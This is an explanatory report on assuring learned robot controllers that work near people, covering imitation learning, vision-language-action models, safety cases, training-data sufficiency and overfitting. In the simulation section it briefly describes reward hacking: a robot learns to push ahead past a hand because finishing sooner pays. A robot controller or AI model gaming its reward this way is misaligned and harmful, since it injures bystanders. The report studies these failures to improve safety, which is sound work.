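# Assuring learned robot behaviour around humans: training data, overfitting and safe operating envelopes

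## What is a learned robot controller, and what does assuring it mean?

A robot controller is the software that turns measurements from a robot's sensors into commands for its motors. Engineers traditionally wrote it by hand, as rules and equations. A learned controller, also called a policy, gets its behaviour from training instead. People record examples of a task, usually by steering the robot through it, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its outputs resemble the recorded actions. Assuring such a controller means building "justified confidence", in the wording of the University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, in a particular property of the controller, which here is the safety of people nearby.

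Factories long kept people safe from robots by keeping the two apart. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) point out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that when a robot is isolated, an engineer only has to show that the isolation works, and can leave the robot's own technology out of the safety argument. A robot that shares a table with someone has no fence around it, so engineers have to assure the way it moves.

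A hypothetical robot arm sorts blocks at a table while a person sits opposite and occasionally reaches in. The arm moves at up to 1 m/s and its controller makes 10 decisions a second, so it can travel 10 cm, about the width of a hand, between decisions. A rollout (one complete attempt at the task, from start to success or failure) that lasts 50 seconds contains 500 decisions. The numbers are illustrative, but this example includes most of the difficulties with assuring learned behaviour.

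### How a controller learns from examples

The arm runs in a loop. Sensors measure its body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a simpler controller turns the action into motor commands, and the sensors then measure the result. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, stress that a robot's actions change both its surroundings and the observations available for later decisions. If the arm knocks over a stack of blocks at decision 40, decisions 41 to 500 all start with fallen blocks on the table.

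In imitation learning the training data are demonstrations: sequences of observations $o_t$ (camera images, joint angles), each paired with the action $a_t$ that the person commanded at that moment. Training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible, on average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

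Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the network assigns to an action, given an observation. The objective is a simplified version of the one that *${\pi}_{0.7}$* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives for a much larger model. No term in the objective represents a person, a distance or a force. If the demonstrators happened to slow down near a colleague's hand, the network may reproduce that. If no hand appeared in the recordings, the objective gives the same score to a network that slows down for hands and to one that does not.

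Imitation can work with little data. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, taught a two-armed robot six fiddly tasks, such as slotting in a battery, with 80–90% success from about 10 minutes of demonstrations. They also note a persistent weakness of the method, that errors compound over time. A small slip puts the arm somewhere the demonstrator never went, which makes the next action more likely to be wrong.

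Larger systems start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. Engineers train it further on robot data to produce a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the red blocks on the left") and outputs robot actions. In *$\pi_0$*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) at the company Physical Intelligence trained a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters on over 10,000 hours of robot data. The same company's π0.7, from April 2026, has about 5 billion parameters, and its training data also include failed attempts, the robots' own earlier rollouts and videos of people doing things. To keep the bad examples from degrading the model's behaviour, annotators score each episode's quality from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and at run time the operators request quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues give a missed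 grasp and a wrong subtask as examples of mistakes. Labels of this kind could give a quick, clean grasp the top score even if the arm moved past someone's face.

Networks of this size are too slow to run for every motor command, so they output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in one pass. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, a 2026 review, explains that this spreads the computing time of one slow pass over many control steps. With π0.7, each chunk has 50 steps, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a new chunk. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so they follow each chunk for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Its UR5e arms run at 20 steps a second, so they follow each chunk for 0.75 or 1.25 seconds. The images used to compute a chunk can be older still, because the training allows for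 up to 240 milliseconds of computing delay. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre in half a second, and a hand that enters its path during that time has no effect on the motion unless some other part of the machine reacts. The sorting arm is a comparatively easy case because it makes a new decision every tenth of a second.

With imitation, the result is also at best as good as the demonstrations, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*. Reinforcement learning is meant to do better. The robot attempts the task and receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to better outcomes more likely. In their version, a second network estimates how many steps remain until success. Actions that do better than the estimate are labelled as improvements, and the VLA then trains on all the data with those labels. People can also step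 in during an attempt and correct it. On some of the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

A reward for finishing quickly does not penalise near misses unless somebody adds a penalty. Eder and colleagues raised a second problem, with robots that learn on the job. A robot using reinforcement learning has to try undesirable actions to find out that they are undesirable, and it does so while the person is at the table.

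The developer's own reports give some idea of where such controllers work today. Amin and colleagues ran their model for 13 hours straight making espresso, for over two hours folding laundry in a home that was new to it, and in a factory assembling boxes for real packaging. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. In homes and factories, people come within reach of the arm. But the published figures cover success, speed and instruction-following, not how often somebody reached in or what the arm did then. They are therefore evidence of usefulness and only weak evidence of safety.

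### A specification that nobody can read

Suppose an engineer programs the sorting arm by hand and includes a rule such as "if the sensor at the table's edge detects a hand, stop". A colleague can ask whether this is the right rule, which the University of York defines as validation. She can also check whether the code implements the rule correctly, which is verification. Both need a specification, a statement of what the machine should do.

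With a learned controller, much of that statement is missing. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 assumes that developers have completely specified a component's safety requirements. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a 2018 analysis of the standard, raises the question of what a specification for recognising a pedestrian would even be. Recognising a hand among coloured blocks is no easier to specify.

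One answer is that "data is the new specification", a slogan that *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) takes as a reason to collect, clean and label data systematically. The 2018 analysis rejects the slogan outright. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set covers only the cases in it. For example, "never strike a hand" applies to gloved hands, children's hands and hands that come from behind the bin, but a thousand recordings of bare adult hands don't specify what the robot should do in any of those cases. Training isn't verification either, because it only fits the network to the recorded examples, and does so imperfectly.

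The objection is strong for safety but much weaker for skill. Nobody can write down how to pick up a crumpled shirt, and recordings of people doing it are probably the best description available. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) makes roughly this distinction. It describes leaving requirements implicit in the data as an appealing feature of machine learning, but a serious problem for rare events such as accidents, where developers still need concrete safety requirements to build and test against. Demonstrators try not to hit anyone, so ordinary demonstrations contain few or no accidents. The section "When is training data sufficient for safety?" covers what a dataset would have to contain to make up for that.

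Writing the requirements down remains hard. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still puts the "specification bottleneck" first among its open challenges. It proposes that large AI models draft candidate requirements, which formal checks, experiments and human reviewers then accept or reject. That would speed up the drafting, but somebody would still have to know that a requirement is missing.

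A safe demonstration does not guarantee a safe result. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum after watching a person do it. The robot's hand and grip differed from the person's, so it met the same objective with a quite different hand motion, and a safety assessment of the person's motion might not have held for the robot's. Steering the robot itself during the recording removes much of this physical difference, but an assessor still has to judge the trained network's motions because the network produces its own.

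### Hazards, risk and the safety case

Safety engineers use "hazard" and "accident" in narrow senses. The University of York defines a hazard as a state of the system from which an accident can follow without anything unusual happening in between. At the sorting table, an arm moving fast towards a spot where a hand may appear is a hazard, even if nobody reaches in. An accident is an unintended event, or a sequence of them, that leads to harm, which here means injury to a person.

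Risk is severity multiplied by probability. If a broken finger counts as 100 times as severe as a bruise, then one broken finger in 100,000 hours and one bruise in 1,000 hours are the same risk. Few people involved in the decision would treat them as equal, which is one reason people can seldom decide whether a machine is safe enough from a single risk figure.

Hazards depend on the surroundings, so an assessor also needs the operating domain, which is the stated set of conditions (places, people, objects, tasks) in which the robot is meant to work. For the sorting arm, this might be "one seated adult, wooden blocks, indoor lighting, this table". The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* adds that the description has to stay correct for as long as the system is in use. If somebody starts using the arm to sort kitchen knives, the old list of hazards is out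 of date, even though the robot hasn't changed.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1 Identifying hazards* says that nobody can prove such a list complete, and asks developers to show sufficient confidence through the way they searched. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* adds that, for robots in complex, open surroundings, even a complete description of the operating context may be intractable. This is much less of a worry for the sorting table than for a kitchen, because the table's owner can decide what goes on it.

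A safety case brings all this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) offers model arguments for systems with learned parts. They cover the development of safety requirements, the analysis of hazards, and designs in which a separate monitor watches over the learned part. The University of York's guidance on safety cases, called SACE, starts with the operating domain and then moves to hazardous scenarios. For the sorting table, the top claim might be that the arm won't injure the person opposite. Supporting claims would cover how fast the arm can stop, how reliably the sensors detect a hand and what the training recordings contained, each with its tests. A reader can then challenge a particular claim, such as the one about hand detection if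 nobody tested a gloved hand. The section "What evidence do standards and law ask for?" covers what standards and legislators require a safety case to contain.

### Finishing the task is a different thing from being safe

Robotics researchers mostly report success rates, the share of rollouts in which the robot completes its task. A success rate doesn't measure what happened along the way. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) instead classifies each rollout as a safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. If an arm sorting blocks freezes because a hand is in the way and never finishes, that is a safe failure. Sorting every block but clipping the person's wrist is an unsafe success, which a conventional benchmark would count as a success.

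In simulation, robots often complete tasks unsafely. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, built 97 tasks, each with a tempting unsafe route to the goal and at least one safe one. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a white bottle leans against the can. If the robot moves the can straight away, the bottle falls, but the attempt still passes the usual goal check. They ran four pretrained models with three versions of each instruction: the bare task, the task plus a general request to be safe, and the task plus a description of the specific danger.

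| Instruction | Task success | Safe success | Share of successes that were unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare task | 33.7% | 9.8% | 70.8% |
| General request to be safe | 33.7% | 10.1% | 70.0% |
| Specific danger described | 22.0% | 5.9% | 73.2% |

Telling the model about the danger made it worse at the task and no safer when it succeeded. Luo and colleagues designed these scenes so that the obvious route is the unsafe one, and the 71% is therefore a rate for such scenes, not for ordinary work.

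*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to recorded rollouts from two existing benchmarks of ordinary tasks, leaving the benchmarks themselves unchanged. Fifteen models had success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their rollouts broke at least one safety rule. On kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful rollouts did. Some of the rules are strict, and count it as a violation to push an object that isn't part of the task by more than 5 mm or tilt a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Readers who consider such small movements harmless may discount these rates, but the strict rules don't explain as easily why a more successful model can be less safe. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but 72.0% of its rollouts were free of violations, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

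Counting violations alone would also mislead, because a robot that never moves commits none. In SafeStage, the model with the fewest unsafe end states, a version of GR00T, also had the lowest success rate, about 11% with the bare instruction. Luo and colleagues suspect that it seldom got far enough to leave anything in an unsafe state.

Fan and colleagues' simulated scenes contain no people, and SafeStage's checks concern objects, so neither benchmark measures how often people are harmed. Both do show that a success rate can't replace a safety rate, even when the success rate is close to perfect.

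### Two meanings of "operating envelope"

Engineers use "operating envelope" to mean two different things, which are easily confused. One is the operating domain, the conditions in which the controller may be used at all. The other, called the motion envelope in this report, is the set of positions, speeds and contact forces the robot is allowed to have, given where people are.

At the sorting table, the arm can be outside its operating domain or its motion envelope without being outside both. If a child climbs onto the chair, the arm is outside its operating domain, even if it is standing still. If the usual adult is sitting there and the arm swings at full speed past her hand, it is inside its operating domain but may well be outside its motion envelope.

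They also differ in how easy it is to tell when the robot has left them. A neural network outputs an action for any image, familiar or not, and the action does not indicate whether the scene is new. Sensors, by contrast, can measure position and speed many times a second. A separate mechanism, called a safety filter, can therefore compare each action with the motion envelope and replace it if necessary, without any account of how the network produced it ("How can a learned controller be held inside those limits?"). The limits still depend on assumptions about the people present, such as how fast a hand moves and how much force it can take, so limits set for a seated adult have not been shown to protect the child.

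## When is training data sufficient for safety?

A thousand recordings of bare adult hands do not show what the sorting arm will do near a glove, so developers need a way to judge whether a dataset is good enough. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* requires them to train the controller to meet its safety requirements, using data that sufficiently represent the operating environment and its scenarios. The data should cover all scenarios in the defined environment. The controller should also not overfit, which means fitting features specific to the training situations and so performing worse in others. To check for overfitting, developers compare its performance on the training and test data and look for a marked drop on the test data.

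This check is only as good as the test data. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that its π0 model and other recent VLAs were evaluated in environments that closely match their training environments. If the sorting arm's test recordings show the same table and the same person as its training recordings, the two scores may agree closely even if the arm fails with anyone else. Recordings are also a poor substitute for running the robot. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) reports that the difference between a controller's predicted actions and the recorded actions in held-out demonstrations often failed to track how well the robot performed in reality.

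### Four properties of a training set

*Sufficiency of training data* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson), the practical guidance that accompanies York's objective, says that a dataset should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

Relevant data match the domain in which the robot will work. For example, Ashmore and colleagues note that a dataset of German road signs isn't relevant to a car in Britain. Recordings of a standing worker beside a conveyor belt would likewise be irrelevant to the sorting arm.

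Completeness concerns how the samples are spread over that domain, including which features occur together. A set of animal photographs is incomplete if the background alone is enough to identify the animal. If the person at the sorting table reaches in only when the bin is full, the recordings include half-empty bins but never a hand reaching into one, and a network could learn to slow down for full bins instead of for hands.

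Balance is the relative number of examples of each situation in the dataset. If the person reaches in once every ten minutes and her hand stays in view for two seconds, then 20 of the 6,000 decisions in those ten minutes involve a hand, or 0.33%. The training objective averages over all the data, so a network that ignored hands entirely could still match the demonstrator in 99.67% of decisions.

Accuracy covers errors in sensors and labels. In a demonstration, the label is the demonstrator's action, so a slip of the hand is a labelling error. Delays also make the data less accurate. If camera images arrive 100 milliseconds late while the arm moves at 1 m/s, each image shows the arm 10 cm behind its position when the demonstrator gave the matching command.

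Two of these demands are in tension with York's word "representative". A dataset that reflects an ordinary day at the table has hands in 0.33% of its decisions, while a balanced one might have them in half. Developers who care about safety will usually want the balanced dataset for training, but they can't use it to estimate how often anything happens at the real table.

### From properties to an argument

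AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, turns these properties into part of a safety case. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) illustrate its six stages with a car that must detect stop signs. They start from the hazards of the whole car and derive the requirement that the detector must correctly locate any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. They translate this into a threshold on a standard accuracy score, which the detector must stay above as rain, fog, glare, lighting, damage and obstruction vary.

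The data requirements follow from that. One is for samples of every viable combination of the listed conditions, and another is for images like those the car's own camera will take. The developers write down why they believe these requirements are enough. They then assemble development data to build the model and internal test data to choose between candidates. Verification data stay separate until the developers think the model is ready. Whoever collects these data should try to make the model fail, for instance with a half-hidden sign in fog and low light, so the set can be deliberately unbalanced.

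Finally, the developers check the data against the requirements and put the results into an argument template. The top claim is that the data are sufficient. It depends on the requirements being right and on the data meeting them, and the template has a separate claim for each property the data must have. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that don't exist in Britain. There are too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. Warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife are too rare, so they merge them into a single class, which evens out the counts but adds no images of the rare signs.

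A developer of the sorting arm could write a requirement such as "the recordings shall include the hands of at least 50 adults, entering from each side of the table at each stage of the task", and attach the counts. A reader can check the counts, but will find it much harder to check whether 50 adults are enough. Paterson and colleagues leave that question to a justification report, which may draw on expert review and statistical analysis. AMLAS does at least require developers to state a number and a reason, which outsiders can challenge.

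The method also suits robot controllers less well than sign detectors. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* focuses on supervised learning from a fixed dataset, particularly for classification. A picture of a road sign has one right label, whereas a robot arm next to a person's hand may have many acceptable actions. The criterion "the same number of samples per class" can't be applied to the arm until somebody decides what the classes of situation are. The arm also moves into states that no demonstrator visited, so even an accurate record of the demonstrator's situations may not represent the situations the network will face.

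### Covering combinations of conditions

The stop-sign example has six conditions with three or four levels each, which already makes 1,728 combinations. For the sorting arm, ten factors might matter: lighting, camera angle, sleeve colour, glove, hand size, side of approach, speed of approach, number of blocks, their arrangement, and what the gripper is holding. With five levels each, there are

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

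combinations. One 50-second demonstration of each would take about 136,000 hours. That is no longer absurd as a quantity of robot data, since *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (2026)* describes a VLA trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories. But it would buy a single example of each combination, for one task at one table, and an eleventh factor would raise the total to about 680,000 hours.

Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering every pair of levels instead. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 25 combinations of levels, so there are 1,125 pairs of levels to cover. One demonstration covers 45 of them, so at least 25 demonstrations are necessary. Known designs cover every pair with 50.

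Fifty demonstrations take less than an hour and would cover every pair of listed conditions, such as a glove in dim light or a glove coming from the left. They might not include a glove coming from the left in dim light. The ten factors give 15,000 triples of levels and each demonstration contains 120, so 50 demonstrations contain at most 6,000, leaving at least 60% of the triples missing. Whether this matters depends on whether the dangerous failures need two conditions or three, which nobody knows in advance for a neural network. Even when a pair is covered, the network may not have learned anything from a single example of it.

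Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed a criterion along these lines, called situation coverage, for testing autonomous robots in a 2015 technical report cited by Ashmore and colleagues. Roughly, it measures how many of the situations the robot could meet are included in the tests, as a share of the total, instead of the share of the program's code that the tests have run. The same measure works for training data. Ashmore and colleagues also cite an algorithm that searches a dataset for large empty regions, which is useful when there are too many dimensions for anyone to spot the gaps by eye.

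Both tools depend on somebody having listed and recorded the right factors. If the person at the table sometimes pushes blocks with a ruler, but "reaches in with a tool" is not on the list, the training data can reach 100% coverage without a ruler in any recording. The algorithm won't find that gap either, because it only searches along dimensions that somebody measured. A coverage figure is good evidence about the known conditions, but it can't show that the arm is ready for whatever happens at the table, because nobody can prove the list complete.

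### What demonstrations leave out

Careful demonstrators produce few near misses, the situations in which the controller most needs examples of what to do. If a demonstrator always keeps the arm at least 30 cm from people's hands, the recordings contain no example of how to recover when the arm is 5 cm from a hand.

Developers can make training data less representative of work around people by keeping other activity out of the recordings. Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations for their study of how robots generalise, and they advise other collectors to keep other moving things out of the camera's view. This is sensible advice for teaching a robot to pour water, but the resulting data contains many tables and bottles and no examples of a second person's hand coming towards the bottle. They also recorded with a cheap, portable hand-held gripper instead of a robot, so their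 recordings can't show how people behave around a moving robot.

How people behave around the robot also depends on its controller. If the arm always pauses when a hand appears, the person opposite may learn that she can reach in whenever she likes, and do so more often and less carefully than she did during the recordings. If engineers then retrain the arm to pause less, she will still have the habits she formed with the old version. The training data describe people's reactions to an earlier controller, or to a human operator. A new round of recordings helps, but the retrained controller may change people's habits again. Recording people while they work with the actual controller is better than collecting data on each separately, though it exposes those people to a controller that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

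Eder and colleagues discussed a related problem with robots that learn from the worker beside them. In 2014, the draft international specification for collaborative robots assumed that assessors would have the hardware, software, workplace and task in finished form, and that they could predict every hazardous condition before deployment. A worker who teaches the robot a new task after deployment breaks both assumptions. Eder and colleagues concluded that the learning process and each newly learned task need their own assurance, and that part of this work may have to happen while the robot is running. Run-time monitoring has an advantage over design-time assessment because it only has to cover the behaviour the robot has actually adopted, rather than everything it might have learned.

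Their position paper reports no experiments and, by their own account, contains more questions than answers. But the argument doesn't depend on the technology of 2014, and it applies equally to a developer who sends a retrained network to a thousand robots overnight.

### Calculating whether the data are enough

Some mathematical guarantees do give an explicit answer to how much data is enough. The usual idea is that safety can't change too abruptly between neighbouring states. Let $h(x)$ be a measure of how safe the state $x$ is, with $h = 0$ at the boundary between safe and unsafe, and let $L$ be the most that $h$ can change per unit of distance. If a sampled state has $h = \gamma$, then every state within a distance of

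$$r = \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

is safe too. Samples deep inside the safe region vouch for large neighbourhoods. Close to the boundary $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero, as does the neighbourhood, so the samples have to lie closer and closer together. In $d$ dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of samples by $2^d$. For an arm with six joints, counting the position and speed of each, that is a factor of 4,096, before anyone adds the position of the hand.

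Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023), in *Failing with Grace*, consider such density requirements hard to satisfy in practice. Demonstrations are especially unlikely to meet them, because careful demonstrators stay away from the boundary. Vlantis and colleagues add that a network fitted to safe trajectories in the ordinary way can be expected to be safe only near those trajectories.

Their own method replaces the missing data with calculation. They divide the space in which a robot moves into cells and, for each cell, compute a box that contains every state the robot could reach in the next step. During training they penalise any overlap between these boxes and the unsafe region. This gives a bound on the worst violation anywhere in the space, including places without data. The bound requires a known equation for the robot's motion and a floor plan with fixed obstacles, so it does not cover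 the person at the sorting table, who moves in ways that no known equation describes. But the work shows that a guarantee can come from a model of the robot instead of a denser dataset.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot itself decide when it has seen enough. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise some reward $R^*$ that the robot can't observe. The demonstrations $D$ are sufficient if

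$$P\big(\text{regret}(\pi_{\text{robot}}, R^*) \le \varepsilon \mid D\big) \ge \alpha$$

Regret measures how much worse the robot's policy is than the best possible one, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as choosing actions at random. The robot samples many reward functions that would explain the demonstrations and calculates its regret under each. For a pessimistic estimate, it takes the value that 95% of these regrets fall below (when $\alpha = 0.95$) and adds a margin for sampling error. If this estimate is below the threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot stops asking for demonstrations.

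Experiments in four simulated environments (a grid of squares, a road with traffic, a lunar lander and a course with a lava pit) compared the new method with two other rules for when a robot should stop collecting demonstrations. Under one rule, the robot stops once its policy no longer changes. Under the other, it stops once it correctly predicts some held-out demonstrations. In the grid and road environments, the new method was almost always correct about whether the robot had seen enough, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out test. Across environments, it was significantly more accurate than waiting for the policy to settle, but not significantly more accurate than the held-out test. Older theoretical bounds would have required over 1.6 million demonstrations to reach a regret of 0.1 on the grid.

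Eleven people then taught the robot in the grid and road environments. It requested demonstrations in 22% of the grid states and 25% of the road states, compared with 45–69% for the alternatives. The participants rated its final behaviour slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On average, 14% of the grid demonstrations and 8% of the road ones were suboptimal, which suggests the method doesn't require perfect teachers.

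This is an impressive test of whether the robot has learned what the teacher wants, but it has a large gap as a test of safety near people. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot and the demonstrator share. If "distance to the nearest hand" isn't among the features, none of the sampled rewards includes it, and the robot can reach 95% confidence that it has seen enough demonstrations without having learned anything about hands. The simulated demonstrations also started from states drawn uniformly at random, including awkward ones that a person at a real table would avoid. Finally, because regret is an average, an arm that sorts perfectly but hits someone once a month has a regret close to zero unless the reward penalises striking a hand very heavily. The experiments used regret thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

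### How performance grows with more places and objects

A developer can also measure how much better a robot does in a new place after training in more places. Lin and colleagues did this for pouring from a bottle and placing a computer mouse on its pad, using up to 32 training environments. The whole study included over 15,000 rollouts on real robots. Testers scored each step of a task from 0 to 3. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of training environments, objects, or environment-object pairs.

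More demonstrations in the same places helped much less. With 32 pairs of environments and objects, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. A dataset's size in hours or recordings is therefore weak evidence of sufficiency, and the number of different places is better evidence. The researchers then trained controllers for four tasks with 32 pairs each and tested them in eight new environments with new objects. Success rates were between 85% and 92.5%. For two of the tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, four people collected all the data in one afternoon.

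A success rate of around 90% after an afternoon's work is good news for usefulness, but getting from there to rare failures is another matter. Lin and colleagues extrapolated that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99. Their score with 32 pairs was 0.933, so the shortfall would shrink by a factor of 6.7 for 37 times as many pairs, which is close to a square root law. If the failure rate $p$ also falls with the square root of the number of environments $N$, then

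$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.10}{0.0001}\right)^2 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 0.01% takes a million times as many environments. Starting from 32, that is 32 million environments with 50 demonstrations in each, or 1.6 billion demonstrations in total. Even at 0.01%, one rollout in 10,000 fails, so the sorting arm would fail about once every 139 hours of work.

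The answer is extremely sensitive to the exponent, i.e. the power of $N$ by which failures fall:

| Exponent | Times as many environments to go from 10% to 0.01% | Environments, starting from 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.75 | 10,000 | 320,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 32 million |
| 0.4 | about 32 million | about 1 billion |

Lin and colleagues had only six data points per curve, from 1 to 32 environments, so no row of this table is a reliable forecast. They also left out a term for errors that more data can't remove, because six points were too few to estimate it. If the rate of such errors is above 0.01%, no number of environments is enough. But better training methods could steepen the curve or lower its starting point, and developers can do more than collect the same kind of data in more places.

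In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to cover the plausible scenarios of a task like cleaning a kitchen by brute-force data collection. They trained their model on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in real homes, but 97.6% of the examples in its first training phase came from other sources, such as other robots, laboratory recordings and the web. The trained model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it. According to *Pi0.5 (pi-zero-point-five)*, an online summary of the work, performance saturated at about 100 training environments, where the model did about as well as one trained directly in the test environment.

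If that holds up, an unfamiliar home need not in itself make a controller perform worse. This would be a major result for robotics, but matching a controller trained in the same kitchen is a modest standard for safety. Both controllers may have the same gaps, for instance if neither's training data included a toddler grabbing the gripper.

*RDGen (2026)* cites two further models, GEN-0 and GEN-1, as evidence that more data from physical interaction and more computing power predictably improve robot performance. *The Curse of Precision (2026)* distinguishes scaling for breadth (new places, objects and tasks) from scaling for depth (in its case, high-precision manipulation), and describes the two as largely independent. The sorting arm needs both, because it has to recognise any hand and pass it at the right distance. A developer who has shown good scaling in one can't assume it in the other.

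All these curves show task performance. No bystander reached into the scene in Lin and colleagues' experiments, so the curves can't show how fast dangerous contacts would become rarer. Such contacts might decline faster than task failures if most failures are dropped blocks, or hardly at all if the additional environments are as empty of people as the first 32.

### What simulated data can add

A simulator can generate situations that demonstrators avoid, such as a hand 5 cm from the gripper, without risk to anyone, and can repeat them with every glove and sleeve colour. Working through the 9,765,625 combinations for the sorting table would take a single real arm over 15 years, while a thousand simulated arms running at normal speed would finish in under six days. Ashmore and colleagues mention cost and ethics as reasons to create additional samples instead of collecting them, and both reasons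 apply to recording people nearly being hit.

Simulation largely removes the objection that there are too many combinations, but it doesn't fix an incomplete list of factors, because the simulator contains only those that somebody programmed into it. If nobody thought of the ruler, it will be missing from all ten million virtual scenes.

Simulation also raises the question of whether the virtual table resembles the real one. Paterson and colleagues explain that under AMLAS, developers have to consider the gap between their samples and the real environment when they validate the data. This is comparatively easy for images, because a developer can photograph real gloves in real dim light and check whether the network responds to them as it does to the simulated ones. Friction and contact forces are harder to check, and people are the hardest. Suppose the simulated person always pulls her hand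 away when the arm comes close. A robot trained by trial and error in this simulator can learn to push ahead because it finishes sooner that way, but at the real table, somebody looking at her phone won't pull her hand away. The University of York lists this kind of problem, known as reward hacking, among the challenges that developers should show they have dealt with.

To test the simulator, a developer could reproduce some of its near misses at the real table with a padded dummy hand. This would show whether the cameras detect the hand and whether the arm moves as it did in simulation, but not how a person reacts. To learn that, the developer has to observe real people near the moving arm, protected by something other than the controller while it is still being tested.

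## How does overfitting to training situations make a robot fail?

A controller can reproduce its training recordings almost perfectly and still fail in use. Three separate faults can cause this, each with its own remedy, though people tend to call all such failures overfitting.

A large network can fit the peculiarities of individual recordings, such as a moment when the demonstrator's hand slipped, and then score worse on test recordings than on its training data. It can also learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanied the right action, which is called shortcut learning. For example, an arm might slow down for full bins instead of for hands. In compounding error, small mistakes carry the arm further and further from the situations in the demonstrations.

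Comparing scores on training and held-out recordings reveals the gap, because a slip in one recording doesn't recur in the others. It doesn't reveal the shortcut, because the bin is also full in the held-out recordings whenever a hand appears. It also doesn't reveal compounding error, because a demonstrator steered the arm throughout the held-out recordings, so the network's own mistakes don't affect the next image.

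A shortcut called causal confusion is a particular problem for a robot that should slow down near people. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described it in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) with the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a network trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is already on.

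The sorting arm's inputs include its current speed, which plays the same role as this light. Suppose the demonstrator switches to a lower speed for the two seconds in every ten minutes when a hand is in view. A network that always keeps the current speed gets two of those 6,000 decisions wrong, one when she slows down and one when she speeds up again. It agrees with her 99.97% of the time on both training and test recordings, but at the real table it never slows down.

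### How small mistakes add up

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad compounding error can get. Suppose a rollout has $T$ decisions, each scored from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the controller's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters.

Until its first mistake, the robot is in situations of that kind. The chance that it has made a mistake by a given step is therefore at most the sum of the error rates up to that step, and this sum is never more than $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, every step after a mistake costs 1. Each of the $T$ steps then adds at most $T\varepsilon$ to the expected cost:

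$$J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J(\hat{\pi})$ is the controller's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's.

Suppose the sorting arm differs from the demonstrator in one decision in a thousand, at a constant rate. The chance of at least one mistake in a rollout of 500 decisions is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

and if the arm never recovers from a mistake, the expected number of bad steps is

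$$\sum_{t=1}^{500}\left(1 - 0.999^{t}\right) \approx 107$$

The bound itself gives 250, because it also covers cases in which the mistakes cluster at the start. If the arm recovered from every mistake within one step, it would average half a bad step per rollout. The ability to recover therefore changes the average by a factor of about 200, but a test on held-out recordings would show 99.9% agreement either way.

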